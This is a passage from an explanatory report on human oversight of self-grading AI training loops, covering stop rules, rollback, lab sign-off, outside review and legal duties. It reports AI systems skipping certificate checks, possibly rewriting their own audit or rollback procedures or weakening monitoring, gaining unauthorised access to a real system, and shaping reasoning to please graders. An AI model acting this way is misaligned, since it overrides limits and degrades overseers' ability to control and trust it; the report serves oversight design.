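The three people should fill in the numerical limits before training starts, when nobody has a promising result to defend. If several rows apply, the relabelling comes first because the other results depend on the labels. Otherwise, the lowest applicable row takes priority.

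In the invented five-round audit, the judge–truth gap grew from 7 points to 27. If the limit is any growth significant at the 99% level, the fourth row applies in round 3, when the gap reached 16 points. Accuracy had fallen by only one point by then, so a team watching accuracy alone would have continued. Because the audit takes place before the update, the bad verdicts from round 3 would not have affected the weights.

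Stopping the loop should be easier than restarting it, because a needless stop wastes some computer time, while missing a necessary one can put a fault into every later version. Whoever signs off on a restart should state what went wrong and what has changed since.

Running out of time or money is also a reason to stop, but not a reason to accept the latest version. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends naming the ways a loop can end, such as success, blocked, stalled and exhausted, so that nobody mistakes an exhausted loop for a successful one. Of 50 publicly shared loops for AI agents, 74% named their end states. About a fifth relied mainly on a model's judgment to check the work, and only one loop relied mainly on a person. These loops direct finished models rather than train new ones, but they suggest that automated loops seldom depend mainly on a human decision.

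### Going back to an earlier version

To roll back a round, the developer needs more than the solver's old weights, because the task writer and the judge may have changed in the same round and the stored data may contain labels from a faulty judge. For each accepted round, the developer therefore needs to save all the models, their instructions, the data, the scoring software and the training program's internal state. In the image experiment, Wu and colleagues saved that internal state along with the weights and confirmed that the next round started from the accepted version. A team should also practise restoring a round in advance.

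Continuing with clean data may not remove a fault. Pu and colleagues experimented on a system that rewrites both an AI agent and its own method of improving that agent. When they gave it test tasks with untrustworthy security certificates, it added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tests. The developer has to find the round where a fault entered and return to a version from before that round.

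Pu and colleagues also warn that a system able to rewrite its improvement process might change the auditing or rollback procedures. The saved copies and the program that restores them should therefore be on a system the loop can't write to. In their survey, they find that researchers studying reusable improvement methods mostly measure gains in ability, and much less often test whether people can still intervene successfully.

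### Sign-off at the laboratories in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI for much of their own research, so they too face the practical question of how to divide authority. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and the agents carry out well-defined parts of the work.

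Directing a task at the start is different from approving the result at the end. If agents produce three days of work for each day a person works, that person can't check it all by redoing it. They have to sample it or rely on automated checks, as in a self-grading loop.

OpenAI, at least, has the power to stop. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company kept its advanced training paused while it set up alignment benchmarks, and its safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of development. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

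Monitoring helps only if the agents can't switch it off. An agent could, for example, take a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring. Denying the agent access to the monitoring is stronger protection than telling the agent to leave it alone, and PROCTOR restricts most of its models by denying access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review that takes place before the company uses a new model internally. It lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block an action, and it includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model's comments on an assessment of itself may be useful, but under the rule Wahi recommends, they would count only as advice.

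Mistakes in training do get through. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, lists several that Anthropic disclosed. In one production run, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and on other occasions its grading put pressure on the models' written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model may learn to write reasoning that graders like, which makes the reasoning less useful to auditors as evidence of what the model is doing.

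### Review by outsiders

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August 2026 report's claims about the risk from misaligned models.

The terms of the review limit its value. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a company with these powers could block a critical review.

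In November METR published two further assessments, based on much more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't check much of the reasoning in the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR was still able to disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it.

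An earlier disagreement, over Anthropic's February 2026 report, was sharper. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also reveal what an internal search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 records for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during security tests. AI agents carried out the search and missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident of unauthorised access to a real system. Staff found these records while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found no other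 case as serious, though a model still did most of the reading.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's and said they would assess training pipelines as well as finished models. This comes closest to outside review of a self-grading loop. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR, an outside evaluator, is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges the social ties and works in a building that also hosts some AI company staff. Its published criticism shows that it can still disagree in public. But Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that can only publish a report can't reject a round or stop a training run.

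### Legal duties

It is unclear whether any law or company safety framework specifically requires checks on training data that a model has graded. The closest legal duty may be in Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must manage the quality of training data, including how they label it, and keep the data as free of errors as possible for its purpose. This could apply to labels from a model judge, but the article doesn't mention such judges or set an acceptable error rate.

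In the United States, proposals in October 2026 included the Frontier Act and Anthropic's draft variation on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered Anthropic's version stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

A developer who may fall under a general data-quality duty should keep the signed decision for each round, along with the audit results, the limits in force and the versions of the judge and the solver. Without those records, the developer would struggle to show later that anyone had checked the labels before training.
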